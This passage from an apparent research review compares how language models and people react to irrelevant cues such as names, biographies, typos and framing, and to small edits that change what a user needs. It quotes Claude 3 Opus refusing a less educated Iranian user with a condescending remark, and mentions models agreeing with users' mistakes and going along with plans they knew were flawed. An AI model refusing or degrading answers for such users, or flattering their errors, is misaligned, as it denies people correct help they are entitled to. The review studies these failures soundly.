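Few people introduce themselves with a biography or state their race, but many reveal their name, for example when they ask for help with an email. ChatGPT can also remember a name from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to the same request when the user's name suggested a different gender, race or ethnicity.

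Another model, GPT-4o, compared the replies and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. This let OpenAI study patterns across millions of real requests without researchers reading the conversations. On a set of public chats, GPT-4o's judgements about gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but its judgements about race and ethnicity matched less often.

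OpenAI reports that accuracy and hallucination rates were consistent across groups. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. They were most common in responses to requests for a story. Tone, complexity of language and level of detail also differed occasionally. A user's name is almost no evidence of how complex an explanation they can follow, so simplifying an answer because of the name doesn't adapt its style to the user's needs.

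The contrast with Claude's 26-point loss is less stark than it looks. OpenAI studied its own models, and GPT-4 lost at most about 3 points in the follow-up experiments with biographies. Much of the contrast therefore comes from differences between the companies' models, not between names and biographies. Also, the 0.1% counts stereotypes, not wrong answers.

A name is also much weaker evidence about a person than a biography. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly for users it takes to be educated and 70% for users it takes to be uneducated. A biography that makes clear the user has little education can lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. If a name only raises the estimated probability of little education from 20% to 22%, and the assistant's behaviour changes in proportion to that estimate, accuracy falls by half a point. The same difference in treatment would then be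 easy to miss in an experiment that varies names, even if it were obvious in one that varies biographies.

There is some evidence that a name alone can affect accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave each PhD student's biography a male and a female version that differed only in the name. Averaged over the three countries, Claude 3 Opus scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA with the male versions and 77.4% with the female versions. They report this difference as statistically significant, but they used only three pairs of names, and GPT-4 showed no consistent gap.

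OpenAI still tests for the effects of names. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it used over 600 prompts in which the user first gives a name more common among men or women, such as Brian or Ashley. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. A newer model could do well on these prompts and still have biases that GPT-4o mini lacked. The score also measures only harmful gender stereotypes, not whether accuracy is still the same for every group.

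### When the user claims expertise

The PhD students' biographies are also a test of claimed expertise. All of the students were in computational linguistics or a related field. A user with that background has no special need when the question is about school science or a common misconception, so the right option is the same as for anyone else.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 mostly gave as many correct answers as they did without a biography. Claude's results depended on which student was asking:

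| Biography | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA (%) | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| American man | 80.7 | 95.2 |
| American woman | 78.7 | 95.0 |
| Chinese man | 82.2 | 95.7 |
| Chinese woman | 81.0 | 95.3 |
| Iranian man | 75.8 | 92.9 |
| Iranian woman | 72.3 | 91.3 |

Claude was clearly less accurate only for the two Iranians, although it should have been less accurate for all six students if the credential itself had made it give up correct answers. It scored higher on TruthfulQA for the other four than for a user with no biography, though the gain for the American woman was only half a point. The country may not fully explain the Iranians' losses, because the biographies came from different real people and so also differed in wording. The American and Chinese results are mildly reassuring about credentials, but the claimed expertise was outside the subject of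 the question. An expert who also states a wrong opinion about their own field would be a harder test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite several experiments in which models repeated users' mistakes or agreed with a user's answer whether or not it was true, and a credential could make this more likely.

None of this shows whether the models adjusted their level of detail, because they only had to choose an option. Two other papers suggest that users like it when an assistant does. In *ExPerT* (2026), people at every level of expertise gave higher satisfaction ratings to replies fitted to the expertise they had reported than to ordinary replies. During the conversations, some participants also began to rate their own expertise higher as a topic became familiar, while others rated it lower after meeting concepts they didn't know. A credential stated at the start of a conversation may therefore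 be a poor guide to what the user needs later.

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) analysed conversations between users and an assistant. Users tended to be less satisfied when the assistant underestimated their expertise, especially in complex tasks. They also engaged more when the assistant's level was close to their own. These are only correlations, and the researchers used predicted labels for expertise and satisfaction. Clumsily worded questions, for example, might lead the assistant to underestimate a user's expertise and, separately, to give worse answers.

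User satisfaction also doesn't show whether an adapted reply is still correct. A novice may be very happy with a simple explanation that is wrong, because they lack the expertise to notice the error. An experiment on adaptation therefore has to score each reply's correctness separately from its level of detail, or an assistant that tells novices pleasant falsehoods could appear to adapt well.

### From a guess about the user to an answer

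These shifts require information about the user to influence the answer. A message contains many clues to who wrote it, including explicit statements, names, dialect and choice of topic. Combining these clues helps a model predict text, and the probing experiments reviewed by Kearney and colleagues suggest that models form estimates of the user. Later training can link those estimates to particular kinds of answers.

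Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest one way this link could do harm. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If the model can tell that a user resembles those raters, it could learn to give that user the popular misconception. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Their own results only partly support this explanation. As it predicts, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users in the main experiment on the TruthfulQA questions that target a model's weaknesses, but not on the rest. But Claude's largest losses were on SciQ, a set of science exam questions that isn't designed around misconceptions, so raters' preference for comfortable falsehoods doesn't easily explain them.

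A system that tracks needs must also estimate who the user is, unless the request already makes the need plain. Let u stand for a kind of user and n for a need. The probability of each need is then

P(n | request) = Σ_u P(n | request, u) × P(u | request)

where the sum runs over all kinds of user. Suppose that a message about ice makes it 80% likely that the user is a chemist. If 90% of chemists who write such a message want a technical explanation and 20% of other people do, the probability that this user wants one is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. An assistant with no estimate of the user's background would have to guess the right depth from the rest of the message.

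On the cue-following reading, the assistant might hold the same estimate of who the user is. It would have learned that technical answers got approval when the user seemed to be a chemist, and it would give such answers without estimating what the user needs. Finding a representation of the user inside a model is therefore no evidence for one reading over the other. Altering that representation and seeing the answer change would not be enough either, since both readings predict that result.

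The readings differ more clearly when the request shows what the user needs. If the chemist adds that the explanation is for a ten-year-old daughter, the share who want a technical explanation might fall to 5% for chemists and everyone else. The formula then gives 0.05 whatever the user's job, so the job should stop affecting the answer. Similarly, every user who asks a multiple-choice exam question needs the right option, so education and nationality would not affect the answer if the need were estimated well.

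By that standard, Claude 3 Opus failed badly with the less educated Iranian user, but we can't tell from the failure which process produced it. Claude may have learned to pair such descriptions with simple or evasive answers, or it may have estimated the user's need and got it wrong. In one reply, it told a user that the question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and gave the risk of misleading them as a reason not to guess. That reads like a condescending judgement about what would serve the user. The reply is weak evidence of need-tracking, because a model's stated reason may not be what actually produced its answer. But it does show that unequal treatment isn't by itself evidence against need-tracking, since an assistant can track needs while relying on a prejudiced picture of the user.

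## Whether people who respond to needs show the same shifts

A model's shift is hard to judge without knowing how much people's answers would change in the same situation. If typos lower a model's accuracy by six points, the drop looks bad when the same typos wouldn't affect people, but unremarkable when people's accuracy would fall by ten. Some researchers have given people and models the same altered text, though mostly in surveys and labelling tasks, where nobody needs help. Others have studied doctors and public officials, whose job is to meet people's needs, but didn't give the same cases to an assistant.

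### Labelling texts under altered instructions

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, compared how people and five open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, labelled short texts. They began with a plain instruction, such as to rate how offensive a text is using one of five labels, and then altered it. They expected people to ignore edits such as typos, capital letters or a reversed list of labels, but to be affected by edits such as new labels, added definitions or a reminder to be careful.

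The human part covered two tasks, rating offensiveness and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had ten prompts, including the original. Ten American annotators labelled each text under each prompt, and each annotator saw only one prompt per task. The models labelled each text 100 times under each prompt.

People's labels differed from those under the original prompt by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the models. Small samples inflate the human figure, so the gap may not mean that people are more sensitive. If half of all people would call a text offensive, two groups of ten who read the same instruction would typically differ by about 22 percentage points, while two sets of 100 answers would differ by about 7. A second group of people given the original prompt would have shown how much human labels vary by chance, but the paper doesn't report one.

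Chance inflates the divergence for every prompt, so the variation between prompts is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so the choice of edit affected people much less. The real difference may be smaller, though, because Li and colleagues chose six of the nine edits in each task for having caused the largest, middling or smallest shifts in the models. This guaranteed a wide range of shifts in the models but not in people.

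The table shows which edits changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount.

| Edit | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| New labels or a new scale | Yes, both versions | Yes |
| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Reordered labels | Yes (reversed) | No (shuffled) |
| Typos in the labels | No | Yes |
| "Be careful with your answer" | No | Yes |
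| Capitals in the labels | No | No |
| A different conjunction, such as "and" for "or" | No | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |

Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant, when chance alone should produce about one. However, the test treats answers as independent. Each annotator labelled 20 texts under the same prompt, so one unusually strict person could push 20 answers in the same direction. The results for reversed labels, confidence scores and the reminder to be careful were only just significant, and they may not be significant in a test that accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

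People were less affected than the models by typos and reversed labels, but we can't conclude that they were unaffected. Reordering the labels caused some of the models' largest shifts among the edits that should have been neutral. Only the reminder to be careful affected people much more than it affected the models.

Changing the labels shifted both groups' answers the most, but this is the weakest evidence that the groups share a flaw. Replacing five verbal labels with a scale from 1 to 7 changes the task. Someone who would have chosen "moderately offensive" now has to decide which number that is, so even an annotator who understood the instruction perfectly would have to answer differently.

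### Medical students and models reading the same cases

Medical cases are closer to real requests for help. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 clinical texts to 36 medical students and four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. For each text, three students and all four models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the case called for a test, referral or other resource.

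Of the 800 texts, 500 came from 100 patient cases and health questions, each in five versions: the original, one with the patient's gender swapped, one with gender removed, one with hesitant wording, and one with exclamations and words like "really". The other 300 came from 100 exam-style cases, each presented as a written case, a dialogue and a summary.

For gender and style, Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by *mutual information*, which is how much the answer to the original tells us about the answer to the edited version:

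I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the edited version, and the sum runs over all four combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher than the models on nearly all the questions and edits. The paper concludes that the students' decisions were more stable.

This measure has a serious problem because mutual information can't exceed the variety in the answers, so a respondent who nearly always gives the same answer must score low. For example, a model that recommends self-management in 2% of cases and never changes an answer would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in half of the cases and changes 15% of the answers, equally often in each direction, would score 0.39 bits. The student would look almost three times as stable as the model despite changing far more answers.

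The models' real answers were about this lopsided. They almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a test or other resource. Students' higher scores may partly reflect their more varied answers. The re-analysis by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, is another reason for caution.

The design also put the students at a disadvantage. No student read two versions of the same case, so the paper compares one student's answer to the original with another student's answer to the edited version. The students agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), so this comparison makes them look less stable. Because one problem favours the students and the other favours the models, the experiment doesn't show which group was steadier.

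The students' recommendations changed more than the models' when the format changed. To make the dialogues, one copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and another played the patient. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's replies. After reading summaries instead of the original cases, students recommended self-management over 30% more often and extra resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations stayed about the same. Each format had 300 readings, so disagreement between individual students can't easily explain such a large change in one direction.

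But the summaries may have left out clinical facts. The simulated doctor asked one question at a time and stopped once it was confident of a diagnosis, and the simulated patient answered only what it was asked. If the original case mentioned a dangerously low blood pressure and the doctor never asked about it, the summary would probably leave it out. A student who then found the case less alarming would be responding sensibly to the facts in the summary. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and also suggest that models may be better than people at reading text written by models.

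The models' steadiness is also less impressive than it looks, because they already recommended tests or other resources for nearly every patient, so their averages had little room to rise. The students were still in training, and experienced doctors might have noticed when a summary lacked something important.

### Survey questions

Survey researchers have known for decades that wording affects people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react in the same way. They altered American opinion-poll questions in five ways:

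- rewording a neutral question to begin "Wouldn't you agree"
- asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it
- reversing the order of the options
- adding or removing a middle option
- adding "don't know" as an option.

They also added three kinds of typing error to the questions, which they expected people to ignore. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each question 50 times.

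No model reacted as people do to all five changes. People answering written surveys tend to favour options near the top of the list. The three Llama 2 models without chat training shifted in the same direction as people, but four of the other models shifted in the opposite direction, which copying people's survey habits can't explain.

All nine models also shifted significantly with at least some of the typing errors. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading phrase "Wouldn't you agree" changed its answers by 5.5 points on average, while one way of scrambling letters inside words changed them by 28.7. The 70B Llama 2 model without chat training was much closer to people. The leading phrase changed its answers by 7.3 points, and none of the typing errors had a significant effect on those questions.

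Further training made some of these differences larger. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive to biased wording than the original models but more sensitive to typing errors. In 29 comparisons, typing errors significantly affected both versions, and they affected the chat version more in 23 of them.

Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of the five human biases from earlier research and didn't survey any people, so they couldn't compare the size of the shifts. Their evidence that people ignore typing errors comes from work on word recognition. Someone can recognise a scrambled word and still answer differently, perhaps because the question now looks careless. Li and colleagues found that label typos affected people in one of the two tasks they tested, which gives some reason to doubt that people's answers are unaffected by typos.

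### How easily researchers misjudge people

An earlier experiment found that models did well at a task even when the instruction was irrelevant to it. Its researchers took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do. They assumed people would do badly without a proper instruction, but they didn't test this on people.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), a team that included two of the original researchers, then tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* Participants read two sentences and answered yes or no. The intended task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, but some participants saw an unrelated remark instead of the instruction. When the remark was about the annoying inflections of Middle English, people's answers were correct for the intended task 79% of the time. GPT-4 scored 75%, GPT-3.5 67%, and two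 smaller models 83% each. People apparently defaulted to the same task as the models, so doing well without a useful instruction did not distinguish the models from people.

The difference appeared when the instruction clearly asked for another task. When it asked whether the sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 still answered whether the second sentence followed from the first. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions.

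The result of the comparison can also depend on the conditions in which people work. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated an experiment in which people had performed strongly at understanding short puzzle statements. People again performed strongly when they could look back and forth between the statement and the question. When the question came directly after the statement and rereading was harder, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon 180B. A model can use the whole prompt while it answers. A human baseline for a typo-ridden case could depend on whether the person reads it once at the end of a shift or has five quiet minutes with it.

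### Texts that divide people also divide prompts

Even if people and models react to different edits, they may find the same items difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three, all PhD students, independently classified each text, for example by deciding whether it was about gun control. Language models classified the same texts using the same written rules.

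For one analysis, they wrote 64 versions of each study's prompt by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition of the topic and the classification rules. Seven open models classified the texts with all 64. If p is the share of versions that lead to a "yes", the measure of disagreement is

2p(1 − p)

This is the probability that two versions drawn at random, where the same version can be drawn twice, lead to different answers. The table shows the average, as a percentage, for the seven studies where the human coders agreed more.

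| Model | Texts on which all three people agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6 | 17.3 |

For six of the seven models, changing the prompt made roughly two to four times as much difference when people had also disagreed about the text. The same six showed this pattern in the other seven studies. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the models, was about equally unstable whether or not people had disagreed.

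Some of this pattern could be noise. When GPT-OSS received the same prompt ten times, it changed its answer at least once on 11.2% of the texts people agreed on and 40.6% of the texts they disagreed on. But noise can't explain the result for Gemma 3 27B, whose answers changed across ten runs on only 0.9% and 2.0% of these texts, respectively.

These results fit the earlier account of option order, in which a small push changes the answer only when the choice is already close. They also suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the text or the rules rather than the model. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people.

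However, the people in this analysis worked from only one version of the rules, so it doesn't measure how much they would shift. Leaving out the classification rules is also much more than a surface change, because a model without the definition of "climate security" has good reason to answer some borderline cases differently.

### Doctors who see the same facts in different words

Most of these participants were labelling texts or answering survey questions. Doctors, by contrast, routinely estimate what other people need, and several well-known experiments varied how a case was presented to them.

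In the 1982 paper *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues asked 424 physicians, as well as patients and graduate students, to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants saw survival figures. Out of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Out of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other participants saw the same figures expressed as deaths, with 10 patients dying during surgery and none during radiation.

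When the figures showed survival, 84% of the physicians chose surgery, compared with only 50% when the figures showed deaths. Both versions carry the same information, and physicians can work out either number by subtracting the other from 100. They were choosing for themselves, though, and might advise a patient more carefully.

Later work supports framing effects of this kind but suggests that the first experiments can overstate their size. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a related problem, about saving lives in an epidemic, with over 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found a clear effect, about half as large as the original.

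Researchers also dispute whether such effects are mistakes. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice of words can convey information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer from the phrase that it probably was. Similarly, a colleague who mentions that 10% of patients die may be hinting that this is a lot. The framing would then be weak evidence about the need instead of a need-irrelevant feature. This defence is less convincing when the reader has the full figures for both treatments.

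Adding an option can also change a doctor's decision. In their 1995 paper *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir described a patient with arthritis of the hip to 287 family physicians in Ontario. Several drugs had failed, and the patient was about to see a surgeon. Some physicians were told there was one drug left to try, and others were told there were two. The share who prescribed a drug was 19 percentage points lower when there were two. The second drug can't have made the first one worse, so the difficulty of choosing seems to have led some physicians to prescribe neither.

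It isn't clear how general this effect is. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments on whether having more options makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied. The average effect was close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Most of the experiments involved consumer goods and much longer lists, so they don't refute the result with physicians, but they show that extra options don't reliably discourage people.

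### When the patient asks for a drug or behaves badly

In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Richard Kravitz, Ronald Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to the practices of 152 doctors in California and New York. Some actors described symptoms of major depression. Others described an adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event for which there is much less evidence supporting antidepressants. At each visit, the actor asked for Paxil by name, asked for medicine in general, or made no request. The table shows how often the doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

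| Condition | No request (%) | General request (%) | Request for Paxil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31 | 76 | 53 |
| Adjustment disorder | 10 | 39 | 55 |

A request is somewhat relevant to the need, because it shows that the patient is willing to take a drug, and a drug can't help a patient who won't take it. For depression, requests also led to better care. Without a request, 56% of the actors portraying depression received at least minimally acceptable care, which could be a drug, a referral or an early follow-up. This rose to 98% after a general request and 90% after a request for Paxil. But willingness to take a drug doesn't make it more effective for an adjustment disorder, and requests increased prescribing for that condition by at least as large a factor as for depression.

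A later experiment, reported in 2014, found the same kind of effect with other drugs. John McKinlay and colleagues showed 192 doctors videos of actors playing patients with sciatica or knee arthritis. About 20% of the doctors said they would prescribe oxycodone, a strong opioid, to a patient with sciatica who asked for it, compared with 1% when the patient made no specific request.

Rudeness is a closer parallel to the experiments on tone. In *Do Patients' Disruptive Behaviours Influence the Accuracy of a Doctor's Diagnosis?* (2017), Henk Schmidt, Tamara van Gog and colleagues asked 63 trainee family doctors in Rotterdam to diagnose six written cases. The clinical facts stayed the same, but in one version of each case the patient was difficult, such as aggressive or demanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for difficult ones. The doctors spent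 about the same amount of time on both kinds of patient.

In a companion experiment, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, with 74 trainees in internal medicine. The trainees remembered slightly fewer clinical findings about the difficult patients and more of their behaviour. This suggests the bad behaviour took up attention the trainees needed for the diagnosis. Both experiments came from the same research group and used written cases and trainees, so we don't know how large the effect is with experienced doctors and real patients.

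A ten-point drop is larger than most effects of mild rudeness on the models in the earlier experiments, but smaller than Llama 2's drop when the prompts became insulting. The comparison is very rough because the tasks were different and the doctors read about a patient who had been rude to someone else, whereas the models were insulted directly.

### Public offices and the sender's name

For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos emailed over 19,000 local offices in the United States, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs' offices. The emails asked simple questions, such as how to enrol a child in school, and were signed with either a typically White or a typically Black name.

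Offices answered 72% of the emails from senders with White names and about 68% of those from senders with Black names. Their replies to senders with Black names were also less likely to be cordial. A sender's name is clearly irrelevant to the need, since it doesn't change how to enrol a child. Further tests suggested that hostility towards Black people explained the gap better than assumptions about the sender's social class did.

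Other officials have shown a similar bias. In *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller reported that American election officials were less likely to answer questions from people with Latino names than from people with White names, and that the answers they sent to people with Latino names were worse.

Ignoring an email is a different failure from giving a worse answer, and an assistant almost always replies. The closest result for assistants comes from OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT, but it counted harmful stereotypes, so we can't compare its rate with the rate of ignored emails.

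### People and models compared by feature

These professional studies show that people who are trying to meet a need can shift a great deal. They give little evidence of how large a typical shift is, because researchers chose features they expected to matter and striking results are more likely to become well known. They also don't show how a doctor would react to a stray separator or a few extra spaces, which are among the edits that affect some models most.

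In the table, a comparison is matched if people and models received the same material.

| Feature | Shift in people | Shift in models | Direction | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels or rating scale | Clear | Clear, often the largest | Both change, partly because the task does | Yes |
| Reordered labels | In one of two tasks | Larger | Not compared | Yes |
| Typos in labels | In one of two tasks | Larger | Not compared | Yes |
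| Gender and style in medical cases | Smaller by a flawed measure | Larger by the same measure | Not compared | Yes, with students |
| Summaries and dialogues written by a model | Towards self-management | Little change on average | Different | Yes, but clinical facts may be missing |
| Wording of survey questions | Regular biases in earlier research | Mixed | Often opposite | No, the human results come from other studies |
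| Survival or death figures | 34 points between versions | Not tested here | Unknown | None |
| A second drug to choose from | 19 points less prescribing | Not tested here | Unknown | None |
| Request for a drug | More prescribing | Not tested here | Unknown | None |
| Rude or difficult behaviour | Less accurate diagnosis | Mixed for mild rudeness, lower scores for some models after abuse | Partly the same | None |
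| Name of the person asking | Fewer and less cordial replies | Rare stereotypes, and lower accuracy for female names in one older model | Unclear, because the outcomes differ | None |

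## What happens when the need changes and the wording barely does

Most of the edits so far should not have changed the answer, so an assistant that always sent the same reply would pass every test of that kind. The other half of the test is to make a small edit that changes what the user needs and check whether the answer changes to match. The cue-following reading predicts that the answer will change too little.

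### Contrast sets

The method comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which raises the concern that large test sets often have gaps that let a program score well with a crude rule. In one collection of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appeared in pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. A program could therefore treat "cat" as a sign that the second sentence didn't follow. Testing it on more pairs from the same source wouldn't expose the rule, because those pairs would have the same gap.

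Gardner and colleagues recommend that people who know a test well edit its items by hand, changing each as little as possible while still changing the right answer. In one item, an astronaut followed a normal career "once she was picked" by NASA. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a program passes only if it gets every item in the set right.

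Researchers built contrast sets for ten existing tests and ran a strong program of the time on each. BERT judged 93.8% of film reviews correctly in the original test and 84.2% of the edited ones. On DROP, a reading test, another program's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers also took four of the tests themselves and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so the edits hadn't made the questions much harder.

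The most revealing result came from a program that works out which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both sentences right in roughly 30% of pairs, but it managed only 17.3%. Getting one sentence right apparently made it less likely to get the other right. A program would produce this pattern if it had a fixed preference for "talks" or "demanded" and mostly ignored what followed.

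A good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one. As Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write every possible edit, so the sets can show that a program makes mistakes near a given item but can't confirm that it never does.

### The surgeon riddle and other altered puzzles

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Researchers at Mount Sinai changed the story to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, which removes the puzzle. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother, according to Mind Matters (2025). The researchers also changed a medical ethics case about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, so that the parents consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

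*Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to illustrate how patterns in training data can mislead a model. They show that the error happens, but we need a larger set of puzzles to estimate how often.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made a plain version of each of 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the plain version, he rides out on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times without extended reasoning. They were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the plain versions. A group of 100 people showed the reverse pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the plain versions right.

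Familiarity seems to explain part of the models' trouble. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each riddle, some could recite much of the rest. The more of a riddle a model could recite, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the plain version.

Still, the models did respond to the edits. They used a trick interpretation for 82.7% of the riddles and 49.7% of the plain versions, a fall of 33 percentage points. People's rate fell by 52 points, from 63.3% to 11.6%. So the models changed their approach too little, though some did much better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both versions and usually dropped the trick when it no longer applied.

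The comparison with people is uneven. Each person answered three riddles and three plain questions in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models received every question separately. The researchers also excluded answers to riddles that people already knew, so the people had no memorised answer to repeat. People can make mistakes with familiar material too. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the example of people who answer a question about Moses and the Ark without noticing that it should be Noah.

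A user who sends an almost correct copy of a famous riddle may have misremembered it, in which case the original solution could be useful. The best reply would probably answer the question as written and mention the usual version. A model that gives only the usual answer has still failed to use what the user wrote, but the user's need is debatable, so the puzzle is a poor stand-in for a request with a clear goal.

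Medical exam questions give similar results, at least for older models. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". Performance fell by over 25% for GPT-4o and over 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only about 9 to 16% for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Some drop was to be expected, because a model now has to rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one.

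### Adding a fact that changes the answer

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, keep the original question and add a few sentences that make a different option the best one. In an invented example, the question is where someone should go to read quietly, and the right option is "library". Adding that a brass band is rehearsing in the library and the park is empty makes "park" the right option.

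Their measure counts how often a model sticks to its old answer. If *a* is the right answer to the original question, the measure is

P(model chooses *a* after the update | model chose *a* before the update)

Questions the model got wrong at the start don't count, and neither does a switch to a new wrong answer. A score of 0% means the model never kept an answer that the update had made wrong.

Twelve models answered 100 questions from each of two tests of everyday knowledge, and in most cases they updated their answers. On average, they kept the old answer in 11.0% of cases on CommonsenseQA and about 19% on Social IQa, which covers social situations. The rates were 5.5% and 15.9% for GPT-5.4, and 22.5% and 21.1% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

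The test may be easier than it looks. Average accuracy rose after the update on both tests (from 86.0% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA), probably because the added sentences pointed clearly to one option. A model could do well by picking the option that best matched them. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote the updates, and the formal human check of their quality covered a different set of questions, so some "failures" may be cases where the old answer was still reasonable.

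### When the literal question misses the goal

A more everyday question spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to get their car washed at a place 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. The wording draws attention to the distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up with 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

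*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests in which someone plans something that an unstated obstacle prevents, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request contains numbers that invite a calculation. A model had to identify the obstacle and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

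These scores are weak evidence of how often assistants fail in normal use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that a strong model had failed. Every request also contained an obstacle, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. The replies are more informative. In 44.0% of cases, GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle but went along with the plan. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the relevant facts without the original task, the models could often supply them. So in many of the failures, the model had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it.

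### Testing with and without the hidden requirement

To account for models that always object, Li, Zhang and colleagues paired each request with one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is fine. Their test set, CORE-100, has 100 of these pairs, which typically differ by a word or two. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which changes the sensible choice because a couch is too heavy to carry.

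Each model chose between two actions, seven times per version. One action met the hidden requirement, like driving to the car wash, and the other was the tempting shortcut. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose the action that met the requirement. The last column is the difference between the two versions, which would be 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignored the requirement. (The paper's figures are rounded separately.)

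| Model | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
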